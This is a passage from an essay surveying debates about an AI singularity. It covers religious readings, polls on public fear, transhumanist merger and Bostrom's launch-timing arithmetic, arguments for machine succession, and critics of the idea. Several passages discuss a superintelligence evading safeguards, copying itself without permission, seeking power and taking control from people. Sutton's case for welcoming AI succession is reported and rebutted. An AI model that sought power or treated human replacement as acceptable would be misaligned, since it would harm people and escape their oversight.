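The scholar of religion Robert Geraci traces the story back further, to Jewish and Christian prophecy. He uses the term "Apocalyptic AI" for a movement whose main authors are Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. According to Geraci and Robinson (2019), *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, its followers divide the world into mind and body, and into machine and biology. They feel alienated because biological minds learn slowly and die, and they expect people to escape this alienation by uploading their minds into a glorious world of computation. Geraci finds the same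 structure in Revelation and 4 Ezra. In Apocalyptic AI, technology brings a paradise on Earth before it overthrows biological life, just as in Christian prophecy Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the Earth is destroyed and the New Jerusalem is created.

This account is mainly about hope. Moravec and Kurzweil promise salvation. The pattern only partly fits Yudkowsky and Soares, who predict an ending with no new world after it. Beth Singler, one of the contributors Geraci and Robinson introduce, argues that both the hope and the fear come from anxiety. Another contributor, Syed Mustafa Ali, objects that Geraci leaves out the history and politics of race and colonialism.

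Even a close resemblance does not refute the prediction. A nuclear war would look much like Armageddon, and the missiles that could cause one exist. But Geraci's reading helps explain how people could become certain of such a prediction without much evidence, which is a reason to give their certainty little weight and assess their arguments separately.

### Fear and scepticism as political tools

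A different complaint is that fear of extinction distorts policy now, whatever happens later. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the peer-reviewed literature on existential risk from AI. They searched two large academic databases in September 2024 and found 233 entries. Removing duplicates and papers that did not fit their criteria left 81. At least two of the three read each paper in the final sample.

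Bareis and colleagues found that many papers defined AI by comparing it with people, as a rival in a contest. A considerable share also assumed that machines would become conscious or sentient, usually without evidence. Many calculated the probability or date of a catastrophe. One paper argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and another put the chance of human-level AI within a few years at 5%. Bareis and colleagues think that such figures make guesses look precise and turn the people who publish them into "experts". Almost no paper discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment and politics.

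They also adopt the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's criticism of "if and then" scenarios. A writer says that if a certain machine existed, terrible things would follow, and readers soon forget the "if". This is a fair warning to anyone who applies Jonas's rule, because people who dwell on the terrible things can easily stop asking how likely the machine is.

The evidence about policy is thinner. Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction to the European Parliament in 2023, and that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety testing and made AI companies legally liable for harm. The governor of California rejected the bill. These examples show that the fear reached lawmakers, but not that it displaced action on present harms. Bareis and colleagues also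 argue that ties between technology billionaires and the Trump administration helped bring the idea of existential risk to the centre of American policy. That example is weaker now, since Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The review's sample is also limited, because it excluded blogs, books and commentaries, which Bareis and colleagues acknowledge dominate this debate.

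Some people suspect that AI companies promote talk of uncontrollable machines because it attracts attention and investment. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, considered the opposite possibility. He suggested that companies that profit from AI might spread doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation, as the tobacco industry spread doubt about the harms of smoking to protect its sales. He expected the tactic to work well because the subject is uncertain and companies could quote many sincere sceptics.

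Baum thought in 2018 that most scepticism about superintelligence was honest, and his paper is more about what could happen than what had happened. His point still matters for the charge against fear, because if companies can profit from both alarm and doubt, whether an opinion suits a company is little evidence of whether it is true.

### How wording changes what the public seems to fear

Across many American polls in 2026, the share of people who seemed to fear extinction from AI ranged from about a quarter to nearly three-quarters. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the highest figure. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults on 24–27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't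 care* (2026) reports the lowest, from a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. A September Politico poll and an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos fall between the two. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appears to give the exact figure for the Politico poll.

| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
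| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico, in Common Dreams, September | Risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% see at least a moderate risk |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH, October | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% see a high risk |
| The Argument, in Jain, May–June | Likelihood that humanity would go extinct because of AI | 27% think it likely |

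The share is lower when the question makes a stronger claim. A person can worry about something that "could potentially" threaten survival without thinking it likely to do so. Timing and sampling explain some of the differences, since the lowest row covers voters who answered before the summer's incidents. But they can hardly explain the 40-point gap between the Quinnipiac and ABC polls, which both surveyed adults within weeks of each other.

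Journalists can widen the gap further. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described what seems to be the Politico result in terms close to the poll question, but Landymore (2026) reported the Politico poll under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. People can see a moderate risk without being terrified. When YouGov (2026) let 1,099 adults choose any words that described their feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical".

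Polls about AI also may not measure fear of a singularity. In October 2025, YouGov interviewed 1,770 adults for Yahoo, and 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Android Central (2025) reported this under a headline that most Americans expect AI to destroy humanity. Someone could consistently believe both, because AI could destroy humanity without being more intelligent than people, but that person would not be afraid of superintelligence.

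Showing whether fear is growing requires asking the same question repeatedly, but Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* reports that comparable long-run data on AI are rare. YouGov has one useful series asking people how concerned they are that AI might end humanity. In 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults said they were very or somewhat concerned. According to MarketingProfs, the figure was 36% of 1,110 adults in late 2024. Since 2023, the concerned share has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals but has barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups lived through the same events, so politics probably affects how people interpret them.

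Age does not affect worry about AI in the same way across countries. Americans under 30 worry more than those over 60 about how fast AI is developing, according to the Los Angeles Times report on a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. In Russia, the oldest people worried most. The pollster Russian Field asked 1,800 adults there whether fears of AI escaping human control are justified or exaggerated, and 59% said justified, including 68% of those over 60 and 49% of those under 30, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026).

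### Jobs, children and control

More people see a high risk of other harms from AI than of extinction. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI will hack secure computer systems, 65% that it will eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people will lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. Theusch, who mentioned *Terminator*, said his main worry was that a line of self-driving trucks would take his work.

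People tend to fear for jobs in general more than for their own. In March 2026, 70% of respondents to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) said AI would probably reduce the number of job opportunities. A year earlier, most workers in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expected job losses but did not expect their own jobs to disappear.

Parents and others also worry about children, though some of this worry is older than AI. In a YouGov survey about technology in general, 79% of respondents were concerned about its effects on children's development, while 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race.

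"Control" covers at least two fears. One is that people will come to depend on machines for their decisions, which could happen even if the machines were perfectly obedient. The other is that machines will act against their makers' wishes. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, an answer that fits either fear. When Quinnipiac's interviewers asked people to choose, 52% worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports another September poll with a result in the same direction. A policy that kept every machine obedient would not address the more common worry, that humans will use AI to do harm.

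Many Americans also fear that politics will go wrong. In April 2026, Chapman University's annual survey of American fears found that 51.9% of 1,221 adults were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm politics, and 49.7% that it would harm the economy, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. More people, 61.1%, feared corrupt government officials.

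### From fear to policy

The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults before launching its statement in October 2025. It reported that 64% wanted superhuman AI to be built only after it is proven safe and controllable, or never. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. A year later, 64% in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast. The matching figures are a coincidence, since a person can think AI is developing too fast and still oppose any ban.

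Quinnipiac's September poll is a better comparison. When asked what American AI companies should do, 30% of respondents said the companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. Support for stopping was less than half what the institute found. But the institute asked about superhuman AI, while "powerful AI systems" could include products that people already use. Quinnipiac's respondents could also choose slowing down instead of stopping. Someone could consistently want slower progress on AI in general and no superhuman AI at all, and several signatories of the October statement said something close to this. The polls suggest wide support for restraint, but they do not show that most Americans want AI development to stop.

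Surveys also show little sign that people act on the fears they report. In the survey that Jain presented, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high. Some may not believe the answer they gave. Others may feel, as Theusch does, that they can do nothing about it. Jonas would have said that these people had carried out the first of his duties, to picture the danger, but not the second, to let it move them.

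## The transhumanist case for welcoming the singularity

Transhumanists hold that people may and should use technology to exceed their biological limits, and many of them hope that a singularity would make this possible. People who fear a singularity usually compare it with life going on much as it does now. Transhumanists object to that baseline because it includes ageing and death for everyone.

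### What transhumanists value

The philosopher Max More gave the movement its modern form in a 1990 essay, "Transhumanism: Toward a Futurist Philosophy". Like humanists, he respects reason and cares about this life over any afterlife, but he regards human nature as a stage that people can leave behind. In "A Letter to Mother Nature" (1999), he thanked nature for her work, complained of its flaws and announced amendments to the human constitution, beginning with an end to ageing and death. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, the early reply to Joy, he argued that billions of people need the medical and material benefits of the technologies Joy feared and would not agree to give them up. Forcing them to, he argued, would turn a "utopian fantasy" into a dystopia.

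In "Transhumanist Values" (2003), Nick Bostrom treated the opportunity to explore life with greater than human capacities as the central value. A chimpanzee cannot grasp what it is like to be human, and he suggested that people may be just as unable to picture the best lives open to beings with greater capacities. He thought this exploration required global security, technological progress and wide access, so that it would not be reserved for an elite. He gave special weight to avoiding extinction because it would end the opportunity to explore.

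In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), the sociologist James Hughes opposed both those who would ban human enhancement and the libertarian transhumanists who would leave it to the market. He wants democratic governments to check that enhancements are safe, make them available to everyone and protect each person's right to control their own body. This approach suits enhancements that arrive one drug or implant at a time, because voters can see how each one works out, but it suits a singularity badly because change would outrun the legislatures meant to govern it. Transhumanists who accept Hughes's condition therefore have a reason to want the change to be slow.

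### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil expects people to merge with the machines rather than face them as a separate species. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he writes that AI "is not an alien invasion", because people make it and it extends their reach, as a stick did for the first hominid who picked one up.

Kurzweil expects that in the late 2030s, robots the size of red blood cells will enter the brain through its capillaries, without surgery. They will wirelessly connect the brain's top layer to artificial neurons in the cloud, much as a phone connects to distant computers. Because the cloud isn't limited in size by a skull, he expects human intelligence to grow a millionfold. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he calls this expansion the singularity, keeps to his date of around 2045 and predicts that people will improve their own thinking fast enough to keep up. He told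 Science Friday that machines would probably pass for human somewhat before 2029, the date he had originally predicted.

The plan also depends on staying alive until the 2040s. Kurzweil claims that medical progress already gives people who are careful about their health about four months of life expectancy for every year they live, so that each year shortens their remaining life expectancy by only eight months. He expects this gain to reach a full year for every year lived between 2029 and 2035. After that, their remaining life expectancy would grow as they aged.

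His predictions about computers have been much more accurate than his predictions about the human body. In 2009 he predicted that by 2024 technology could return him to a biological age of forty, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a book chapter critical of him, says this does not seem to have worked. He now writes that the next ten years will bring 175 years of progress at today's rate, but his older rule, under which the rate of progress doubles every decade, gives at most 20. To get 175, the rate would have to double about every 19 months. That is close to the pace in his own data for computing power per dollar, which has doubled about every 18 months since 1939. The new figure seems to describe computers, but his argument needs it to hold for medicine, where a trial in human patients takes years however fast the computers are.

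Kurzweil's timetable also leaves a gap. If AI surpasses human intelligence by 2029, as he expects, and the nanorobots arrive in the late 2030s, people will spend about a decade alongside separate, more intelligent machines, without the protection of merging with them. He has to answer that those machines will reflect humanity because people made them, but people who worry about alignment dispute this.

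### Fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil accepted much of Joy's account of the dangers, but replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, an exchange in Technology Review with the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, he added that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations. He also expected a general ban to drive research underground, where the least scrupulous people would do it.

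Kurzweil instead proposed fine-grained relinquishment, giving up particular dangerous features of a technology and keeping the rest. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, had proposed that engineers agree not to build physical devices able to copy themselves in a natural environment. Kurzweil supported this, along with a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle called the broadcast architecture. A device of this kind has to receive the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server rather than storing them, so its operators can stop the copying by stopping the broadcast.

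This is a good answer to Joy about gray goo. Self-copying is a distinct feature that engineers can leave out, and a nanotechnology industry could do most of its work without it. Intelligence is harder to restrict this way, because the same ability to plan and solve new problems makes an AI system both useful and dangerous. An agreement could still forbid some specific abilities, such as an AI system copying itself to new computers without permission. But Kurzweil conceded in *The Singularity Is Near* that nothing gives absolute protection against strong AI, since a greater intelligence can get around safeguards that a lesser one designed. He relied instead on people building good values into AI and merging with it.

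### Whether the human part would still matter

Suppose the merger works and a person's intelligence grows a millionfold. The original brain then supplies about a millionth of the total. If the artificial part also runs a million times faster, it does more than eleven days of thinking in each second the brain takes to respond. The brain would seem to contribute little, if anything, to a decision.

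Hugo de Garis, a researcher who tried to build artificial brains, argued in *The Artilect War* (2005) that a speck of engineered matter added to a human brain could compute so much more than the brain that the result would be a machine in human disguise. In his view, a mother who had it put into her baby would have lost the baby.

Transhumanists reply that the change would be gradual. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that scans a thin layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program to simulate it. The patient presses a button to switch between the living layer and the simulation. When the patient can no longer tell the difference, the surgeon removes the layer and moves on to the next, until the whole mind runs on a computer. Moravec concluded that a person is a pattern and can survive a change in the material carrying it, just as people survive the replacement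 of most of their atoms.

That argument is about copying a mind faithfully, but Kurzweil's merger changes the mind a millionfold, and a long series of small steps can still produce an unrecognizable one. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* raises a more practical worry about who a person is when part of their identity is stored in the cloud. Whoever runs the servers would have some power over that part, which is a good reason to take Hughes's demands seriously.

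A better defence of merger is that the slow biological brain could set the goals for its cloud extension. Hunger, fear and affection depend heavily on old regions of the brain, and they direct the newer cortex even though the cortex does most of the reasoning. The same arrangement might work with the cloud extension, but evolution had a very long time to fit the cortex to the older regions. Engineers would have to make a vastly more capable system reliably pursue the biological brain's goals, so merger would still require them to solve the alignment problem, this time within a person.

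### The argument from present lives

Even people who don't want to merge with machines might want superintelligence for the medical advances it could bring. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how much risk those advances would justify. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, who may die during surgery but will certainly die of the disease without it. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette because a player who puts down the gun is safe, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day.

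He considers only the interests of people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Average remaining life would then be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it now instead of never raises life expectancy when

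(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any *x* below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97.1%. On this calculation, someone who put the danger at 95% should still go ahead, and only someone almost certain of catastrophe, as Bostrom believes Yudkowsky and Soares are, should refuse.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the 1,400-year lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%. The result also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Some people value later years less just because they are later. Bostrom models this with a discount rate of 3% a year, at which a 1,400-year life counts for about 33 years today and a 40-year life for about 18. The right-hand column below applies that rate to the choice between launching now and never launching.

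| Life expectancy after success | Highest acceptable risk, no discount | Highest acceptable risk, 3% discount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 years | 33% | 15% |
| 200 years | 80% | 36% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 44% |

If the risk is 50% and research cannot reduce it, a person who does not discount the future should launch superintelligence at once, while a person who discounts at 3% should never launch it. Many philosophers consider it irrational to discount one's own future. But a person can reach a similar position without discounting, by valuing the next ten years of life more than ten years a millennium away. Bostrom grants that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. The discount has less effect if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. If it were twice as good, the highest acceptable risk at a 3% discount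 rate would rise from 44% to about 72%.

### When waiting makes the launch safer

People could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. In Bostrom's basic model, an average person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year before the launch, and safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it lowers that risk by more than the person's chance of dying that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded.

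Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting removes about 2 percentage points of risk. The loss from waiting that year is about 2.5% × 80%, which is also 2 points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, so the best delay is short, about eight months in Bostrom's table. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year removes 5 points and loses little more than 1, and the best delay is 9.4 years. After that delay, the risk at launch would still be about 19%. With no safety progress, waiting gains nothing, so on this model people should launch at once even if the risk is 95%.

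Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than other people, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, then by the same formula a person with eight years left should accept a launch once the risk is below about 54%, while a child with 70 years left should wait until it reaches about 11%. Bostrom adds that a society which gives priority to its worst-off members should move faster than the average suggests. He acknowledges a contrary view that a life is full at about seventy and later years add little, which would favour the young and a longer wait. But he suspects people hold this view because old age is now often painful and lonely.

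His more elaborate models favour reaching human-level AI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He reasons that researchers will learn most about safety once they have the actual system to test. That is plausible, but the lengths of these pauses depend mostly on his assumptions. In one set of scenarios, he assumes 0.3 years of very fast safety progress, then one year of fast progress, then five of moderate progress. The best pauses repeatedly last 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years because that is when those periods end, so they are not estimates of how long a real pause should last.

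### When future generations count

Bostrom sets future generations aside in this paper, although he became known for arguing that they matter. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003) he argued that if all possible future lives count, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. People alive today would lose everything in such a delay, but almost none of humanity's future would be lost, provided humanity survives the wait.

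Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the risk from AI against the chance that something else destroys humanity first. In the earlier example, the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity in any year, humanity has the best chance of survival if it waits about 29 years, until the risk from AI is just under 1%. When only present people were counted, the best wait was eight months. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he expected selfish actors to accept higher risks.

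The choice of whose lives to count therefore matters more than any number in the debate. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality, and nobody would be here now. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the present-people view as the whole truth, and that voters and governments come closer to it than to caring equally about everyone who might ever live. He is probably right about governments. But a government can care less about future people and still want there to be some, whereas in his calculation the only loss from extinction is the lives it cuts short.

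### Whose operation it is

The comparison with surgery fails on consent, because a patient can refuse. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks unanimity would be too much to ask, but that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of everyone dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom replied to a similar comment that an adviser can work out the odds without deciding for the patient. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not answer Häggström's demand for majority consent.

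Bostrom creates a further difficulty in a footnote by allowing that the risk could stand for the share of humanity expected to die. By the same formula, a plan certain to kill 97% of people would be acceptable if the remaining 3% then lived for 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 is 42. Almost nobody would approve of that. The 97% could be chosen by lottery, which would make the plan as fair as the original gamble, where everyone faces the same danger. And the gamble could end worse than the plan, because nobody survives if it fails.

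Bostrom also models superintelligence as the only source of longer life. He agrees that if less capable AI or ordinary medicine could slow ageing first, the best launch date could be considerably later. Several signatories of the call for a ban want AI that can cure diseases but is not superintelligent. Bostrom's conclusion depends heavily on how likely such medical progress is without superintelligence, but he examines this only briefly.

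Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, predicted that people would still quote it as a reason to speed up. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, soon summarized it in *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026) under a heading that ended "so we should go for it".

### Succession

Merging with machines and living longer could benefit people who already exist. Supporters of succession would accept machines replacing humanity altogether, and some think this would be good.

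Moravec called intelligent machines "mind children" because he thought they would inherit human culture and develop it further than biological humans could. Parents don't usually see it as a tragedy when their children surpass them. In his later book *Robot* (1999), he wrote that people should give these descendants every advantage and bow out when they can no longer contribute.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has become the best-known current defender of the idea. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports his argument that the world has no consensus on how things should go, that people will come to understand intelligence and create it, that the result will surpass present human intelligence, and that power will flow to the most intelligent agents. In *The future of AI*, Sutton concludes that people can see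 AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He also argues, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, that keeping powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical.

The first three steps are reasonable predictions. The fourth is doubtful, since the most intelligent people rarely hold the most power, though a large enough gap in intelligence might change that. Transhumanists don't embrace death even though it has been inevitable for everyone so far, and likewise, even if all four steps are true, they don't show that anyone should welcome the outcome.

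Sutton's technical views also fit poorly with the family comparison. He expects future AI to learn from its own experience instead of from human data, and in his interview with Dwarkesh Patel he criticized large language models for mimicking people. Moravec called the machines our children because he expected them to inherit our culture. A system that learned mainly from its own experience would inherit less of it than today's chatbots do.

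De Garis expected people to fight over whether machines should succeed humans. He divided them into Cosmists, who want to build "artilects" (artificial intellects) vastly superior to humans and see this as humanity's destiny, and Terrans, who want to stop them because an artilect might exterminate us. He thought the Terrans would have to strike before the machines existed, and that the resulting war could kill billions. A third group, the Cyborgists, want to become artilects themselves, and he expected Terrans to fear them just as much. De Garis sided with the Cosmists, with misgivings. His war scenario is speculative, but he recognized that Cosmists ask everyone else to accept a risk for a goal they may find abhorrent.

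### Consent and consciousness

Defenders of succession can point out that people do not consent to being replaced by the next generation either, and that the next generation often rejects their values. But children do not normally shorten their parents' lives, and a person who does not want descendants can still live a full life. Succession by machines could be similar if it happened slowly, through falling birth rates and people choosing to upload their minds. If machines displaced people who still wanted to live, the comparison would fail. A majority vote would not justify this, because a majority has no right to give up the lives of those who voted against it.

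Whether the successors would be conscious also matters. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a future of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. If the machines felt nothing, replacing humanity with them would end everything that matters to anyone. Moravec would answer that a machine with the right pattern has a mind whatever it is made of. He may be right, but there is no accepted test for consciousness, and a machine trained to talk as people do will describe feelings whether it has them or not. His imagined patient can at least experience both the living layer and its simulation and compare them, but nobody could do this for a machine that was never a person.

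If the successors were conscious and happier than we are, a supporter of succession may call it prejudice to prefer our own species. The charge is fair against someone who says that only humans count. But if machine lives are valuable, that is a reason to create some, not a reason for human lives to end, unless there isn't room for both. Supporters also cannot use Bostrom's argument from present lives, because it counts only people who already exist, and those people gain nothing from being replaced. If the lives of successors count as well, so do all other possible future lives, and the case for hurrying largely disappears.

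## Critics who reject the idea of a singularity

Banning, delaying and welcoming a singularity are all responses to something that may never happen. Some critics think the evidence for it is poor. Others are more concerned with who gains when people believe in it. These criticisms are independent, since a prediction can be true or false regardless of whether the people making it are sincere or stand to profit.

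### From "if" to "then"

Alfred Nordmann first criticized "if and then" scenarios in discussions of nanotechnology, and Bareis and colleagues adopted his criticism. A reader who starts debating what rights to give self-improving machines, for instance, has accepted that such machines will exist without hearing any evidence for it. In "If and Then" (2007), Nordmann argued that ethical concern is scarce and that people should not waste it on implausible futures.

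It is still legitimate to reason about what would follow if a singularity occurred. Engineers build defences against floods that may never come, but they have records of how often rivers flood. Forecasters of superintelligence have no such records, so they have often relied on surveys of experts. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) examines the surveys Bostrom used in *Superintelligence* to estimate when machines would reach human-level intelligence. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had run, and people who think the question is silly are less likely to answer it. The results may therefore have seemed to support a belief when they only reflected how common it already was among enthusiasts.

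Fisher and Severini also describe an early forecast of this kind by the historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction to a general "Law of Acceleration". He later extended the law to thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or sooner. One failed forecast doesn't refute the others, but Adams, like the later forecasters, started from a real exponential trend.

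The philosopher Luciano Floridi criticized both believers and deniers in "Should We Be Afraid of AI?" (2016). The believers, whom he called Singularitarians, warn that we would be in trouble if superintelligence appeared. Floridi replied that we would be in even deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared. He called the deniers AItheists, and thought they were wrong to conclude that AI matters little because computers cannot think. Floridi considers true AI logically possible but utterly implausible. In his view, machines succeed because people adapt the world to them. For example, a dishwasher cleans plates well without washing them as a person does, because it works inside a box built for the purpose.

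In *Le Mythe de la Singularité* (2017), the French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia focused on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The law describes one industry's record and doesn't measure intelligence, since a faster computer running the same program is no more intelligent. Ganascia also compared the singularity to gnosticism, a family of ancient religious teachings in which the spirit escapes a flawed material world. His point about Moore's law is the better argument, because the comparison with gnosticism, like Geraci's with Revelation, doesn't refute the idea of a singularity.

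Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, makes a similar complaint about vagueness, objecting that Bostrom describes how a superintelligent program might take over the world without explaining how it would come to exist. Bostrom does list several routes, but none is detailed enough to build from. Grba also sees no reason why software with a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate goal. This misses the argument he is criticizing, which is that power is useful for reaching almost any goal, as defending the queen helps a chess program win.

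### Whether self-improvement would slow down

The philosopher David Thorstad challenged Good's intelligence explosion in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024). He thinks that a claim of long, accelerating self-improvement needs unusually strong evidence, which its supporters have not provided. He expects improvements to become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Slow steps, such as building chip factories, could hold up everything else, and energy and materials are limited. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains, for example in how well programs play chess.

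The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues provided some of the best evidence for diminishing returns in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020). They found that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Fisher and Severini report that the paper's figures suggest research productivity as a whole halves about every 13 years.

Diminishing returns do not rule out an intelligence explosion, because the researchers would be machines and each improvement would add to the research effort. Suppose that every doubling of AI capability doubles that effort, and that each new doubling takes *k* times as much work as the last. Each doubling then takes *k*/2 times as long as the last, so progress speeds up if *k* is below 2 and slows down if *k* is above 2.

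Bloom's figures for chips would allow an explosion, but those for the whole economy imply that progress would slow down sharply. The number of chip researchers rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings of chip density, so each doubling took about 1.15 times as many researchers as the one before, which makes *k* about 1.15. If productivity in the whole economy grows by 1.5% a year, it doubles in about 47 years. Research productivity halves between three and four times in that period, which makes *k* about 12. Nobody knows which case AI research resembles more. If AI research depends on experiments that need scarce chips, doubling the number of machine researchers would also less than double the research effort. Thorstad is right to ask for more evidence, but the evidence he cites does not show that an explosion is impossible.

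The forecaster Theodore Modis argues that anything growing under competition eventually levels off, following an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about when growth will level off. S-curves are a poor guide to the timing. In 2005, for example, Modis fitted one to internet adoption and expected the share of users to settle at about 72%, but Fisher and Severini put the share at about 92% in the United States today.

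### What recent progress has changed

Recent progress has weakened the critics' claims about what computers cannot do more than their other arguments. Floridi compared work on AI to climbing a tree, which is not a first step towards the Moon. Since then, developers have built single systems that can write software, solve difficult mathematical problems and carry out long tasks on a computer. Floridi can still deny that these systems understand anything. The philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn have likewise argued that genuine intelligence may be possible only in living things. No benchmark can settle that question, but a superintelligence could take control from people whether or not it understood what it was doing, just as Floridi's dishwasher cleans plates without understanding them.

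Progress in AI has done less to weaken a 2024 argument by the economist Daron Acemoglu. He wrote that when there is no good information about the right outcome, a model has to learn from what people do and so will not outperform them. Programming and mathematics are exceptions, because a computer can run the program or check the proof. Success in management or design is much harder to measure, so good results in mathematics don't show that AI will surpass people in those fields.

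Better AI doesn't undermine Nordmann's or Ganascia's points. It makes the "if" more likely, but each step from there to catastrophe or paradise still needs its own argument, and transistor counts still don't measure intelligence. Thorstad's doubts are weaker but still stand. AI systems now do part of the work of developing their successors, so the loop Good described has begun, but we can't infer from this whether *k* is above or below 2.

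### The TESCREAL argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL to help explain why so many people are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists hope to settle space and create minds very different from ours. Rationalists here are the community around Yudkowsky, who tries to teach better reasoning. Effective altruists use evidence to do as much good as they can, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future. Torres was editing a series on modern eugenics when they coined the term, according to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*.

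Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the race to AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They think that the movement's racism, ableism and class prejudice remain widespread among the people building AGI, and that the systems these people build harm marginalized groups and centralize power. They also accuse these people of using the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. They group those who fear AGI with those who want to hurry it. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, quotes Torres's view that effective altruists and accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions of the future.

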